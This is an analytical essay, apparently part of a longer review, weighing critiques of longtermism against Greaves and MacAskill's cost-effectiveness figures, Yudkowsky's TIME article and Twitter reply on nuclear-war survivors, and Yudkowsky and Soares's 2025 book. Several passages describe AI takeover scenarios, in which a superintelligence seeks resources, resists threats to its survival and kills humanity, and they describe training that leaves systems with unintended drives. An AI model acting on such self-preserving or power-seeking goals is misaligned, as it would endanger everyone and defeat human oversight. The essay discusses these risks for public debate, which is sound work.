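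Greaves and MacAskill's revised version of *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021) no longer contains the sentence about ignoring the first century. It makes a narrower claim about "the most important decision situations facing agents today", namely how a society or philanthropist should spend unrestricted money and how someone should choose a career. It claims that in these situations, every option that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future, and does much more good there than in the next hundred years or so. Greaves and MacAskill compare only benefits that people can achieve without net harm in the near future. In a footnote about the French Revolution, they deny that their view would justify the guillotine, both because there are moral limits on what people may do to each other and because there is almost always a less brutal way to achieve a similar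 good.

Greaves and Tarsney have since said, in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, that the usual arguments for longtermism support only a minimal form of the view. Those arguments leave open whether effects on the far future should settle nearly all choices, and whether they would still do so after society had invested heavily in longtermist causes.

### From 10^14 to 10^45 lives

The 2021 paper takes six scenarios from Newberry. The number of lives in each scenario is the number of centuries that civilisation lasts multiplied by the number of lives per century.

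| Scenario | Centuries | Lives per century | Future lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth, for as long as a typical mammal species lasts | 10^4 | 10^10 | 10^14 |
| Earth, with digital minds | 10^4 | 10^14 | 10^18 |
| Solar System | 10^8 | 10^19 | 10^27 |
| Solar System, with digital minds | 10^7 | 10^23 | 10^30 |
| Milky Way | 10^11 | 10^25 | 10^36 |
| Milky Way, with digital minds | 10^11 | 10^34 | 10^45 |

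Critics usually choose the last figure, 10^45. Kessler cites it as the number of humans who could exist in the Milky Way. That is a fair statement of what Greaves and MacAskill think possible, provided "humans" includes digital minds. But they don't use 10^45 in any of their estimates of what money can achieve. Their main estimate of the expected number of future beings is 10^24, smaller by a factor of 10^21. They also use a low estimate of 10^18 and a restricted one of 10^14, in which they give no weight to space settlement or digital minds.

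The main estimate still depends on space settlement, since even a 0.01% chance that biological humans will fill the Milky Way adds 10^32 expected lives. Greaves and MacAskill give the smaller estimates for readers who distrust arguments that rest on tiny probabilities of speculative futures.

### One trillion lives for $100

Greaves and MacAskill argue directly for work on AI, and they describe two dangers. A superintelligence might seek resources, try to prevent threats to its survival, and eliminate or permanently suppress humanity. Or an authoritarian leader might use one to conquer the world, then hand power to an AI that preserved the leader's ideology indefinitely. They give each danger only about a paragraph and refer readers to Bostrom, Yudkowsky and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, among others, for the details.

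Greaves and MacAskill admit that they have no hard quantitative evidence about what AI safety work achieves. They cite a survey of 352 AI researchers, who gave a median probability of 5% for an existential catastrophe, and say that even a highly conservative estimate should be at least 0.1% over the coming century. They then estimate that $1 billion of well-chosen spending would avert at least 1% of such catastrophes. This would lower the total risk by 0.001 percentage points, or one in 100,000. A donation of $100 is one ten-millionth of the billion, so it would lower the risk by one in a trillion.

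For comparison, they use insecticide-treated bednets, which save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. The first three rows of the table give their results, and the last applies the same assumptions to the eight billion people now alive.

| People counted | Lives saved per $100 of AI safety work | Compared with bednets |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 future people | 1 trillion | 40 trillion times as many |
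| 10^18 future people | 1 million | 40 million times as many |
| 10^14 future people | 100 | 4,000 times as many |
| 8 billion people now alive | 0.008 | about a third as many |

Current Affairs reports the trillion figure and the assumption of 10^24 people, but not the two lower results. Torres also describes the money as going towards "creating" a friendly superintelligence, whereas Greaves and MacAskill estimate how much it would help prevent a catastrophe. The confusion is partly understandable, because their 2019 version names OpenAI as a possible recipient of donations for safe development and notes that OpenAI is itself trying to build artificial general intelligence.

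The last row of the table seems to support the critics' logical claim. On these deliberately cautious figures, someone who cares only about people now alive should buy bednets. But the result depends on the 0.1% risk. At a 5% risk, the median in the survey, the same $100 saves 0.4 living people, 16 times as many as bednets do. The two causes save the same number of living people per dollar at a risk of about 0.3%. Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that some more speculative project might beat bednets even in the short run, but they don't consider whether AI safety is one.

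A sceptic can reverse the ranking again by doubting that the money would achieve much. Suppose the risk is 5% but a billion dollars averts only one catastrophe in ten thousand. Then $100 saves 0.004 living people, far fewer than bednets do, but 50 lives if there are 10^14 people to come. Counting future people makes the case for AI safety depend much less on whether safety research works. Critics therefore have good reason to be suspicious when a funder counts them, since a funder with no good evidence about the research has a strong reason to do so.

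Greaves and MacAskill list the cost-effectiveness figures among the weakest points of their case. They also say their case depends on how little anyone was spending on AI risk. When they wrote, Open Philanthropy was the only major foundation with AI risk as a key focus, and it spent less than $30 million a year on it. Safety research has grown a lot since then, as Silva's count of conference papers shows, so another $100 may well achieve less now.

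### When total utilitarianism goes

Balwit complained that Torres had left out the assumptions behind this paper too. Greaves and MacAskill use total utilitarianism for their calculations, then examine what changes if they relax it. Torres replies that they are making a case for longtermism, which critics are entitled to attack. Balwit and Torres are both right, but relaxing total utilitarianism affects the arguments about extinction and AI differently.

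Greaves and MacAskill concede that their argument for preventing extinction may depend on a controversial view about the value of creating people, which anyone with a person-affecting view would reject. They think their argument about AI still holds, because an AI that took over might not leave the universe empty. It might settle the stars with a huge workforce of conscious machines, and an authoritarian ruler might want vast numbers of human followers. If the population will be enormous in any case, people with many different moral views can agree that it would be better for those lives to go well, even if they think the continuation of civilisation would be bad overall.

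With this defence, the argument no longer depends on total utilitarianism, but it depends more on a cosmic future. In its most natural version, conscious machines spread among the stars, which is much closer to the picture that Gebru and Torres attribute to AI safety than anything in Beckstead's passage about rich countries. A reader who rejects both total utilitarianism and digital consciousness can still fear the authoritarian ruler or the deaths of people now alive, but the paper doesn't calculate how much those people would benefit from spending on AI.

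Greaves and MacAskill say that aversion to risk strengthens their case, since the projects they recommend guard against disasters. They also argue that people who aren't consequentialists should accept a version of it, because people ought to choose something close to the best option when the stakes are very high and the personal sacrifice is modest. But the argument fails if people may give even modestly less weight to wellbeing simply because it comes later.

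### Philosophers who came after the field

In *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, Tarsney and Thomas (2020) most clearly confirm what critics say about longtermist philosophy. They write that recent defences of longtermism, including those by Bostrom, Beckstead, Greaves and MacAskill, and Ord, all appeal "in one way or another" to the "astronomical scale" of the far future. They cite Beckstead's first two premises as an example. Both worked at Greaves's own institute, and their paper is largely sympathetic to such arguments, so hostility is unlikely to explain their description.

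Tarsney and Thomas also explain why scale matters so much. If ten billion people each have a wellbeing of 1, we could raise everyone to 2 or create new people with a wellbeing of 1.5. A total utilitarian prefers creating the new people if there are enough of them. Someone who cares about average wellbeing prefers helping the existing people, however many new ones we could create, because creating them would never raise the average above 1.5. Tarsney and Thomas prove that the two theories can agree more closely when there is a large enough population that our choice doesn't affect, such as all the animals that have ever lived. Their remark about scale therefore describes how philosophers defend longtermism. They mention AI only as one possible source of existential catastrophe, alongside nuclear weapons, climate change and biotechnology.

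Some defenders have tried to separate the later philosophers from Bostrom. Belfield (2021), in *Response to Torres' 'The Case Against Longtermism'*, accepts many of Torres's criticisms of Bostrom but says that newer versions of longtermism escape them. He is thinking mainly of Ord, who gives several grounds for caring about extinction, but also mentions Greaves and MacAskill. Those two are only partly separate from Bostrom, since in 2019 they quoted his Earth-only calculation with approval and said they were sympathetic to the view that extinction would be astronomically bad.

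These texts can't explain why people first worried about AI, since Yudkowsky's institute and Bostrom's first warning about superintelligence both predate them by more than ten years. Beckstead cites Bostrom on existential risk, and Greaves and MacAskill trace the concern about AI back to the computer pioneers Alan Turing and I. J. Good. They took the argument that AI is dangerous from earlier writers and added an argument for giving that danger priority. As moral philosophers, they neither have nor claim special authority on whether an AI would seek power.

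Longtermist philosophy may still have influenced who later joined the field of AI safety. In the 2021 paper, Greaves and MacAskill imagine a graduate called Adam who can train as either a development economist or an AI safety researcher. They conclude that the reasons for donating to AI safety also seem to make it the better career for him. A researcher who chose the field for Adam's reasons would have the motive that critics describe, although the paper gives no evidence of how many people did.

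## Yudkowsky on survivors, stars and galaxies

Eliezer Yudkowsky was warning about AI many years before Greaves and MacAskill made a philosophical case for working on it. According to TIME's profile *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, he helped found the field of AI alignment and has warned for over twenty years that advanced AI will probably wipe out humanity. If he hopes for a civilisation among the stars, that is better evidence of the field's origins than a philosophy thesis from 2013. But the quotation critics use is a Twitter reply he wrote in 2023, during the argument over his article in TIME.

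### The article in TIME

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI companies for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced model. Yudkowsky thought this was far too little. He argued in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, which TIME published on 29 March, that making superhuman AI safe could easily take 30 years, and that humanity would not get a second attempt if the first failed.

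He called for an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. Governments would shut down the big computer clusters, limit the computing power anyone may use to train an AI, and lower the limit as training methods improve. They would also track all sales of GPUs, the main type of chip used for this work. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster anyway, the others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He wanted diplomats to state openly that preventing extinction by AI takes priority over preventing a full nuclear exchange, and that nuclear-armed allies would run some risk of such an exchange to stop large training runs.

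In the article, Yudkowsky writes about the deaths of people now alive. He says that if development continues "everyone will die, including children who did not choose this". He imagines himself and his partner holding each other because a child called Nina now has a chance to live, and he wants policymakers to realise that their own children will die too. He never mentions space, stars or future generations. That omission is weak evidence about his private hopes, since anyone writing for a news magazine would choose reasons its readers share. But he evidently thought the deaths of living people were enough to justify the proposal.

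The press coverage focused on nuclear war. The headline of Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* is fair if developing advanced AI means everyone dies, as Yudkowsky believes. Readers who don't know he believes this will think he prefers nuclear war to a useful technology. Vice also points out that the countries most likely to bomb each other's data centres in his scenario are the United States and China, which both have nuclear weapons.

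Some readers went further and accused him of wanting to use nuclear weapons. Yudkowsky answered on Twitter that he still supported the taboo against using them first. He meant that the allies should destroy the data centre with conventional weapons, even if its owner had nuclear weapons and threatened to retaliate. On 2 April, another user linked to this answer in a note preserved by Birdwatch Archive (2023), a collection of the corrections that Twitter users attach to misleading posts. The user pointed out that the article doesn't call for nuclear strikes, but described it as a call for treaties and left out the airstrikes.

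Yudkowsky admitted that treaties normally bind only the countries that sign them, and that attacking a country outside the agreement would be extraordinary. He cited Israel's 1981 airstrike on Osirak, an unfinished Iraqi nuclear reactor, as a precedent, although Iraq had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. He didn't expect anyone to adopt a policy of such attacks, but he argued that governments should announce it well in advance, because both world wars began when countries were unclear about what would make them fight.

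Yudkowsky has said something similar about viruses. He favours an international ban on gain-of-function research, in which scientists make pathogens more dangerous to study them, and would in principle accept military force against laboratories working on superpathogens. This doesn't settle what motivates him, because a virus that killed everyone would also end any hope of colonising space. But many people with no interest in space would agree with him about the virus.

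### "How many people are allowed to die?"

After the article appeared, someone on Twitter told Yudkowsky that he had "gestured at nuclear risk" and asked how many people were allowed to die to prevent AGI. He replied that there should be enough survivors in close contact "to form a viable reproductive population, with room to spare", and that they should have a sustainable food supply. He added, "So long as that's true, there's still a chance of reaching the stars someday."

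Truthdig quotes the reply in full, and the wording matches other copies that circulated at the time. Yudkowsky later deleted it, reportedly because he worried that people would misread it as support for a nuclear first strike. Deleting it for that reason doesn't retract what it said. His clarification of the article doesn't either, because it concerns who would use nuclear weapons, not how many deaths he would accept.

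Yudkowsky was giving his own opinion, so Balwit's defence of Bostrom, that Bostrom was only exploring what follows from a theory, doesn't apply here. Many people would have refused to answer the question, but Yudkowsky was answering a lot of hypothetical questions at the time, and joked that he would lose his magic powers if he ever failed "to give an honest answer to an absurd hypothetical question".

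The question asks for a limit, which is different from a plan. A father who says he would pay everything he owns to ransom his daughter isn't proposing to give his money to kidnappers. Yudkowsky's limit is still astonishing, because it would allow almost everyone on Earth to die.

### Torres's explanation

In Truthdig, Torres uses the reply to explain the TIME article. They write that, according to the longtermist framework, the biggest tragedy of an AGI apocalypse would be the "nonbirth" of trillions and trillions of future people, which would be much worse than the deaths of the eight billion people now living. Torres says "this is why" Yudkowsky thinks it worth risking a thermonuclear war to avert one.

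But Torres gives two reasons for preferring the war. One is that AGI would kill everyone, while a thermonuclear war almost certainly wouldn't. The other is that the survivors of a war might still rebuild civilisation, colonise space and create a utopia. The first reason doesn't require anybody to care about future people. If that reason alone is enough to support the article, the article is poor evidence that Yudkowsky is thinking of trillions of unborn people, even if he is.

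Suppose a war would certainly kill a fraction *f* of the world's population and would stop anyone from building AGI. Without the war, AI kills everybody with probability *p*, and otherwise nobody dies. The expected death toll is *f* × 8 billion with the war and *p* × 8 billion without it. Counting only people now alive, the war is the lesser evil whenever *f* is smaller than *p*.

| Survivors of the war | Share of people killed (*f*) | For the war to save lives, the chance that AI spares everyone must be below |
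|---|---|---|
| 7.2 billion | 10% | 9 in 10 |
| 4 billion | 50% | 1 in 2 |
| 80 million | 99% | 1 in 100 |
| 10,000 | 99.999875% | 1 in 800,000 |

The TIME article proposes less than this, because it accepts only a risk of war. We can weigh that risk without counting anyone who hasn't been born. Suppose that an airstrike on a data centre has a 10% chance of starting a war that kills half of humanity. The expected death toll is 5% of the population, or 400 million people. If the data centre had a 50% chance of killing everyone and the strike removed that danger, the strike would save four billion lives in expectation. If the danger was 1%, the strike would save only 80 million and would be a terrible mistake.

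Governments already accept some risk of nuclear war for smaller stakes. Nuclear-armed countries deter their enemies by threatening a war that could kill hundreds of millions of people, usually to protect themselves and their allies from attack or conquest. People can object to this too, but few would attribute it to a hope of settling other galaxies.

The arithmetic doesn't show that Yudkowsky's proposal is wise. A strike might delay a rival's AI project by only a few months, in which case *p* should be the small amount by which the delay lowers the danger. The chance that a strike on China would start a war might also be much higher than the 10% I assumed.

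Some people who share Yudkowsky's worries but think the danger is far lower rejected the proposal as reckless for reasons like these. Yudkowsky thinks disaster is close to certain. In an April Fools' Day post in 2022, he had already called humanity's survival "unattainable", though the date leaves some doubt about how literally he meant it. Most of the disagreement about the article is therefore about how likely AI is to kill everyone and whether bombing data centres would help.

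### The ten thousand survivors

The Twitter reply is different. Yudkowsky gave no number, but if 10,000 people were enough for a viable population and only people now alive count, such a war is justified only when *p*, the probability that AI would otherwise kill everyone, is above 0.99999875. Nobody could know the probability of an unprecedented event that precisely. If there were even one chance in 100,000 that AI would spare everyone, avoiding the war would leave 80,000 people alive on average, eight times as many as the war would. Allowing for "room to spare" doesn't help much. Even with a million survivors, the chance that AI spares everyone would have to be below one in 8,000.

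Yudkowsky's reply requires that the survivors be able to reproduce, which shows that he cares here about whether humanity continues. Someone certain that AI would kill everybody could accept the war just to save people now alive, since 10,000 survivors are better than none, and Yudkowsky sometimes writes as if he were that certain. But if only present lives mattered, 10,000 pensioners would count for as much as 10,000 young adults. Torres is right about the reply, and doesn't need to infer the cosmic hope, because Yudkowsky names the stars as a reason for wanting humanity to continue.

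However, his conclusion doesn't depend on humanity reaching the stars. Greaves and MacAskill's Earth-only figure is 10^14 future lives, assuming ten billion per century. If the 10,000 survivors and their descendants increased by 1% a year, they would number eight billion again after about 1,400 years. The war would then kill eight billion people at once and prevent up to 140 billion lives over those 14 centuries. Together these are about 0.15% of the lives that extinction would prevent. By this count, the war is the lesser evil if AI has more than about a 0.15% chance of killing everyone.

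Counting future people on Earth lowers the required probability from 99.999875% to 0.15%. This is the best reason to share Torres's alarm. The median researcher in the survey that Greaves and MacAskill cite put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 5%. If someone accepted that estimate, treated such a catastrophe as extinction, and gave every possible future life full weight, they would have to prefer a war that killed nearly everybody if it were the only way to prevent AGI. Most people would take this as a sign that something is wrong with this way of counting. They might also think that governments must not kill billions of bystanders, whatever the totals are.

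The war might also only delay the danger, because the survivors' descendants would presumably rediscover computers and could then build the same machines. A delay of several centuries is as good as permanent prevention to someone who counts only people now alive, since they will all have died by then. But if the far future counts too, the war achieves little unless the new civilisation handles AI better than ours. A society descended from the survivors of a nuclear war might be worse at international cooperation, so the case for the war is weaker than it appears from the 0.15% figure, even for someone who longs to reach the stars.

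### What Yudkowsky hopes for

Yudkowsky also writes about the stars in *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, his long work of fan fiction. One passage describes a future "when the descendants of humanity have spread from star to star". They won't tell their children about ancient Earth until the children are old enough to bear it, and the children will weep to learn that death ever existed. *Varieties of Doom*, an essay that quotes this passage, contrasts stories about struggling against distance with stories about struggling against time, and places the LessWrong community's writing in the second group. On this interpretation, the central hope in that writing is to defeat death, and spaceflight is secondary.

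That hope is still transhumanist, so it supports Torres's account of Yudkowsky's intellectual background. But it includes people alive now as well as their descendants. It also can't justify the survivors reply. If everyone could expect another thousand years of life, a war and an AI catastrophe would both destroy far more years of life than they would today, and the war would still be the lesser evil only when *f* was smaller than *p*.

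In the TIME article, Yudkowsky says he would consider exempting AI systems trained only to solve problems in biology and biotechnology, but would drop the exemption at once if it complicated matters. He later said in an interview that he had human intelligence enhancement in mind. He doesn't expect researchers to solve alignment during a pause of a few years, but he thinks smarter people might have a chance. Transhumanists have wanted such enhancement for decades, so critics could fairly quote the exemption as evidence that his transhumanism still shapes his policy ideas, although here he wants enhancement as a means of surviving AI.

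Critics make surprisingly little use of Yudkowsky's early writing about the singularity. Truthdig describes him as Bostrom's colleague in the early Extropian movement. But Torres illustrates the singularitarian dream of a universe waking up by quoting Ray Kurzweil, who expects "dumb" matter to become "exquisitely sublime forms of intelligence". Kurzweil's words can't show what Yudkowsky wanted, and the name of Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute is better evidence that he once looked forward to the singularity.

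Yudkowsky also discusses his hopes for the distant future when interviewers ask about them. After he appeared on the podcast Bankless, the hosts held a follow-up session, published as *Transcript*. It covered what a distant future would look like if humanity survived, as well as how an AI might take over, why people can't simply ask AI systems to solve alignment, and what OpenAI should do instead. He evidently has a picture of a good future, but he can discuss the danger at length without mentioning it.

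### "Galaxies are indeed at risk"

In the other exchange, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, answered a post that called future galaxies "the real value at risk" by writing that "galaxies are indeed at risk". Truthdig quotes Altman's reply but omits the original post, its author and any date. Torres writes that Altman has questioned the "branding" of longtermism but alludes to the same idea when he says that building a safe AGI is important "because" galaxies are at risk.

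Torres added the word "because". In the quoted words, Altman agrees that galaxies are at risk, but he doesn't say that this is why safety matters. He also doesn't repeat the other writer's stronger claim that galaxies are the "real" value, which implies that the people now on Earth matter much less. He may have agreed with all of it, or he may have been making light conversation in a style they both enjoyed, and five words on Twitter are too few to tell which.

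The reply does show that the head of a leading AI company knew this way of talking and was willing to join in. Torres cites firmer evidence in the same article, an OpenAI blog post in which Altman looks forward to humanity flourishing to a degree that nobody can yet fully imagine. Altman wrote this as a considered statement for the company's readers. It doesn't mention galaxies, but it clearly expresses the hope that Gebru and Torres think drives companies to build AGI.

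People often see Altman and Yudkowsky as opposites. Time begins its profile with a selfie that Altman posted in February 2023 of himself with Yudkowsky and the musician Grimes, and calls the two men an unlikely pair, since one builds the systems that the other expects to kill everyone. Torres can reply that they share a vision of the future and disagree only about the route. That may well be true, but a shared vision doesn't explain why one wants to build AGI and the other wants to bomb data centres to stop it. Their different estimates of the danger explain this much better.

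### Small chances and large numbers

Truthdig also quotes Yudkowsky's slogan "shut up and multiply" in connection with his comparison of torture with dust specks, in which he concluded that the torture would be better. The slogan means that people should trust the arithmetic even when the result feels wrong. A reader might therefore expect Yudkowsky to accept Bostrom's calculation about tiny reductions in existential risk.

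Yudkowsky rejects that kind of argument. In 2007 he introduced the name "Pascal's mugging" with a story about a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to kill an unimaginably large number of people. The threat is almost certainly false, but however small the chance that it is true, the mugger can name so many victims that paying seems to have the higher expected value. Yudkowsky thought that a sensible person shouldn't pay, but admitted that he had no satisfactory theory of why.

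In his 2013 essay *Being Half-Rational About Pascal's Wager Is Even Worse*, Yudkowsky applied this to his own field and rejected "multiplying tiny probabilities by large impacts when it comes to existential risk". He reasoned that several coming technologies, including AI, could plausibly decide humanity's fate, so anyone relying on a tiny chance of affecting the future should look for a larger one.

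This is consistent with the argument about torture, because the harm to each person there is tiny but certain, while the harm in the mugging is vast but very unlikely. It is hard to state a principle that allows multiplying in the first case and forbids it in the second, and Yudkowsky didn't claim to have found one.

Yudkowsky rejects Pascal's mugging because of its tiny probabilities, not its large stakes, and in the same essay he takes a happy intergalactic civilisation as the prize. His rejection therefore doesn't show that he has no cosmic hopes, although defenders sometimes cite it as if it did. But it does commit him to a much more demanding case for working on AI than Bostrom's arithmetic requires. If the danger were minute, or if nobody could do much about it, he couldn't justify the work by appealing to the number of future people. He has to show that AI is likely to kill everyone,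 which is what he and Nate Soares set out to do in their 2025 book.

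## A book without the cosmic argument: "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" (2025)

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. It became a New York Times bestseller, so it has probably reached more people than any of Bostrom's papers.

Yudkowsky and Soares claim in the book that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present techniques and present understanding. The title omits the qualification about techniques and understanding. Even Mindplex's *Sorry Mr. Yudkowsky, we'll build it and everything will be fine* (2025), a hostile review by someone who wants superintelligence built, mentions the part about techniques.

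### How the argument runs

Yudkowsky and Soares start with how companies make AI. Engineers run a training process that adjusts billions of numbers until the system performs well, rather than writing its behaviour line by line, and nobody can tell from the numbers what the system is trying to do. Yudkowsky and Soares call this growing an AI rather than crafting one. Training rewards useful behaviour, but it can leave a system with drives very different from the ones its makers wanted. They compare this with evolution, which gave people a taste for energy-rich food that they now satisfy with calorie-free sweeteners.

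If companies keep making such systems more capable, one will eventually be able to out-plan and out-invent everybody. It could kill people without hating them. Soares said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that very smart machines would rearrange the world "for their own weird purposes, and we die as a side effect".

The second part of the book is a story in which one AI does this. In MIRI's *Resources for Part II*, from the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares explain that the story isn't a prediction, since every added detail makes a path less likely. They think the ending is easier to predict than the path, because many paths lead to it.

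Their last premise is that nobody gets a second try. Alchemists repeatedly fooled themselves about turning lead into gold, and humanity survived, but the first serious mistake with superintelligence would kill the people who might have learned from it. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore want an international ban on frontier AI development. In MIRI's *Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?*, they say the ban would need monitoring and strict enforcement.

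A review in Lawfare lists three questions that the book leaves open: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists. These questions are about technology and politics, so readers who answer them as Yudkowsky and Soares do will expect to die, whatever they think about unborn people or other galaxies.

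Yudkowsky and Soares also appeal to the reader's own life and family. In MIRI's *Can a technology really be stopped?*, they describe what people would gain from a ban: "And we would get to live. We would get to see our children live."

The book does discuss a good future with thinking machines. Huntington (2026), in a review with the same title, quotes a passage from pages 91 and 92 in which Yudkowsky and Soares write that a machine could feel joy and marvel at the beauty of the universe if people carefully crafted it to do so. They ask how "to fill the future with wonder and joy", and answer that this "doesn't come free". The passage is part of the warning, because such feelings aren't the most useful ones for a superintelligence to have, and it wouldn't acquire them by luck. The book's argument that everyone would die doesn't depend on this passage.

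### Torres's review

Torres reviewed the book in Truthdig in October 2025, in *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*, and found what it omits more interesting than what it contains. Torres writes that a "techno-utopian" vision lies behind the whole book, though the book "slyly avoids the subject". In this vision, posthumans replace our species and live as "digital space brains" in computer simulations throughout the universe. Torres concludes that Yudkowsky and Soares "don't actually care about whether our species goes extinct".

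The charge depends on a distinction between two kinds of extinction. Terminal extinction happens when our species dies out, and final extinction happens when it does so without leaving posthuman successors. If everybody died next year, humanity would undergo both, but if people first created posthumans and then died out, the extinction would be only terminal. According to Torres, Yudkowsky and Soares count posthumans as part of "humanity", so their warnings about human extinction concern only the final kind.

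Torres doesn't quote a definition of "human" from Yudkowsky or Soares. Greaves and MacAskill do define the word broadly in their paper on strong longtermism, including any descendants of at least comparable moral status, even non-biological ones. The nearest equivalent from Yudkowsky and Soares is in MIRI's *Why don’t you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, where they hope that "humans (or our descendants)" will live alongside strange new civilisations. The word "or" leaves room for a future without *Homo sapiens*. Torres also quotes their statement that humanity should not "go extinct and be replaced by something bleak", which raises the question of whether they would object to humanity being replaced by something wonderful.

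But the book's warning doesn't depend on the definition of "humanity". An AI that killed everyone and left nothing of value behind would cause both terminal and final extinction. The "everyone" in the title includes all the people now alive.

Yudkowsky and Soares also disagree with people who would accept AI replacing humanity. The supplement quotes Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, who asked whether it would be so bad if AIs took over and killed us all. It also repeats a report that Google's co-founder Larry Page accused Elon Musk of favouring humans over digital life. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that wiping out humanity "would be a grotesque tragedy in its own right". They add that killing everyone who stands in the way of one's vision of the future sounds like the behaviour of a supervillain.

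They also object that the successor would probably be worthless. It might not be conscious, and even if it were, it probably wouldn't want to fill the universe with flourishing minds. Soares illustrates this with a parable he wrote in 2023. An AI burns every human for fuel, spreads to other stars and burns the aliens there too. It then builds galaxy after galaxy of elaborate puppet shows that nobody is left to watch.

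Yudkowsky and Soares's statement about a tragedy in its own right contradicts Torres's claim that they don't care whether our species goes extinct. The parable, however, has the cosmic scale that Torres expected to find behind the book. Yudkowsky and Soares didn't consider the topic important for the core argument, but they wrote that they wanted to address it "somewhere, even if not in the main body of the book". Torres is right that people who read only the book will learn little about these hopes. But calling them "dark secrets" is unfair, because Yudkowsky and Soares discuss them at length on the book's website.

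### Three conversations with Yudkowsky

The better evidence in Torres's review comes from three recorded conversations with Yudkowsky. One is MLST's *Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stephen Wolfram on AI X-risk* (2024), a podcast episode of more than four hours with a section on "species succession". As Torres quotes him, Yudkowsky told Wolfram, a computer scientist, that he didn't mind the idea of a better organism replacing him, but was "concerned that the organism won't be better". This is the same objection as in the parable. One remark from such a long conversation can't show that it is his only objection, and the supplement gives another.

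On his podcast The Trajectory, Daniel Faggella asks guests what should come after humanity. According to Torres, Yudkowsky considered in the 24 January 2025 episode whether he would sacrifice all of humanity to create godlike superintelligences that cared about each other, were aware of the world and had fun. If this were the only way to create them, and a reliable one, he said, "I would ultimately make that trade-off." He added that people don't actually face this choice.

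Yudkowsky was giving his own opinion about a hypothetical case, as he was in his Twitter reply about the survivors of a nuclear war. His answer shows that he thinks enough happy superintelligences could be worth more than everyone now alive. That is hard to reconcile with the line about supervillains. He could say that real villains act on uncertain bets, whereas the hypothetical assumes that the plan would work. But he would still disagree fundamentally with the many people who think no future could justify killing everybody.

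Torres introduces the remaining source only as "yet another conversation". It is the follow-up session to Yudkowsky's February 2023 appearance on Bankless, so it is older than the other two. According to the *Full Transcript*, a host asked him to imagine that humanity was still alive in a hundred years and to explain how. Yudkowsky answered that someone would have solved alignment and that the superintelligences were "being quite nice" to any remaining humans.

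He then questioned whether it would be ethical to have human children if people could have transhuman children instead, and compared an ordinary human child to "a very crippled child". He could see the case for letting people already alive choose eternal youth without brain upgrades. In the happy future he described, "beings of light" would have fun in a computing fabric powered by the Sun. He said people might be sentimental enough to "clear all the humans off the Earth" and keep the planet as a park.

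Torres quotes most of this accurately but makes two significant cuts. Yudkowsky remarked, laughing, that some of his friends disagree with him very strongly on this point, and Torres replaces the remark with an ellipsis. Yudkowsky also said that such a future "was always the point" for everyone who had been in this for a long time, then corrected himself: "Maybe not literally everyone, but like, the whole old crew." Torres ends the quotation before the correction, then says that everyone in the AI safety camp has been fighting for this future.

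With the correction restored, this may be the best quotation critics have for their historical claim, because a founder of the field himself says that its early members were fighting for a transhumanist future. But he describes only the "old crew", so the quotation is not evidence about people who joined later.

It isn't clear what Yudkowsky meant by clearing humans off the Earth. The phrase sounds like forced removal, but he attributes the idea to people's own sentiment, and he had just considered letting individuals refuse upgrades. He doesn't explain what would happen to someone who wanted to stay. His comparison with a disabled child more plainly implies that parents would wrong an ordinary human child by having it when they could have had an enhanced one, which is close to what Torres means by eugenics.

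Torres draws conclusions about both men, but Soares doesn't take part in any of these conversations. In his own writing, Soares also expresses a cosmic hope, but one that includes humans. He has hoped for conscious machines that would be our friends and partners as we explore the galaxies.

In the same Bankless session, Yudkowsky argued that nobody can find out how the world works by "psychoanalyzing the people talking about it". He asked listeners to imagine that laboratories could turn laundry detergent into a device that spits out gold but ignites the atmosphere if someone makes it too large. He is right that studying the motives of the people who warned about this wouldn't show whether it was true. But a listener who can't check the technical claims has to decide whom to trust, and motives are relevant to that decision.

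### Three views of extinction

Torres argues in Truthdig that a superintelligence would end our species whether or not it was controllable, so the outcome "is the same either way". Torres's academic work on human extinction gives a reason to reject that conclusion. In it, Torres distinguishes the process of going extinct from the condition of being extinct, and divides opinions about extinction into three main positions. The table applies these positions to two ways a superintelligence might end the human race.

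| Position | The AI kills everyone | The AI persuades everyone, without coercion, to stop having children |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | Very bad, because of the suffering and early deaths | Not bad |
| Further-loss | Very bad, both for the victims and for what the world loses afterwards | Still very bad |
| Pro-extinctionist | The killing is very bad, though a world without people is better | Good |

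Equivalence theorists think extinction is exactly as bad as the suffering and early deaths it involves. Further-loss theorists think the absence of people afterwards is also bad. They can hold this view with or without appealing to the astronomical numbers of future lives that Bostrom counts. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler, for example, writes about the end of singing, friendship and jokes, which people could mourn even if nobody ever left Earth.

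Pro-extinctionists think the world would be better without us, because of how much people suffer or damage nature. Most of them still oppose killing anyone. The philosopher David Benatar accepts extinction only if it results from people deciding not to have children. A few fringe groups advocate mass killing, but otherwise people in all three camps have reason to oppose an AI that would kill everyone.

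Torres is an equivalence theorist, with some qualifications, and wants to prevent such a catastrophe because of the suffering and deaths it would cause. Torres adds that knowing the whole world was about to end could cause a despair that ordinary disasters don't. Neither reason depends on the value of people who might exist later, so opposing extinction by AI doesn't show that someone secretly hopes for posthumans.

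The two outcomes in Torres's review are also very different on the equivalence view. If a superintelligence killed eight billion people, that would be the worst catastrophe in history. If people instead freely chose, over several generations, to become posthuman or to have posthuman children, *Homo sapiens* would end without anyone dying early, and an equivalence theorist would not object to the extinction itself.

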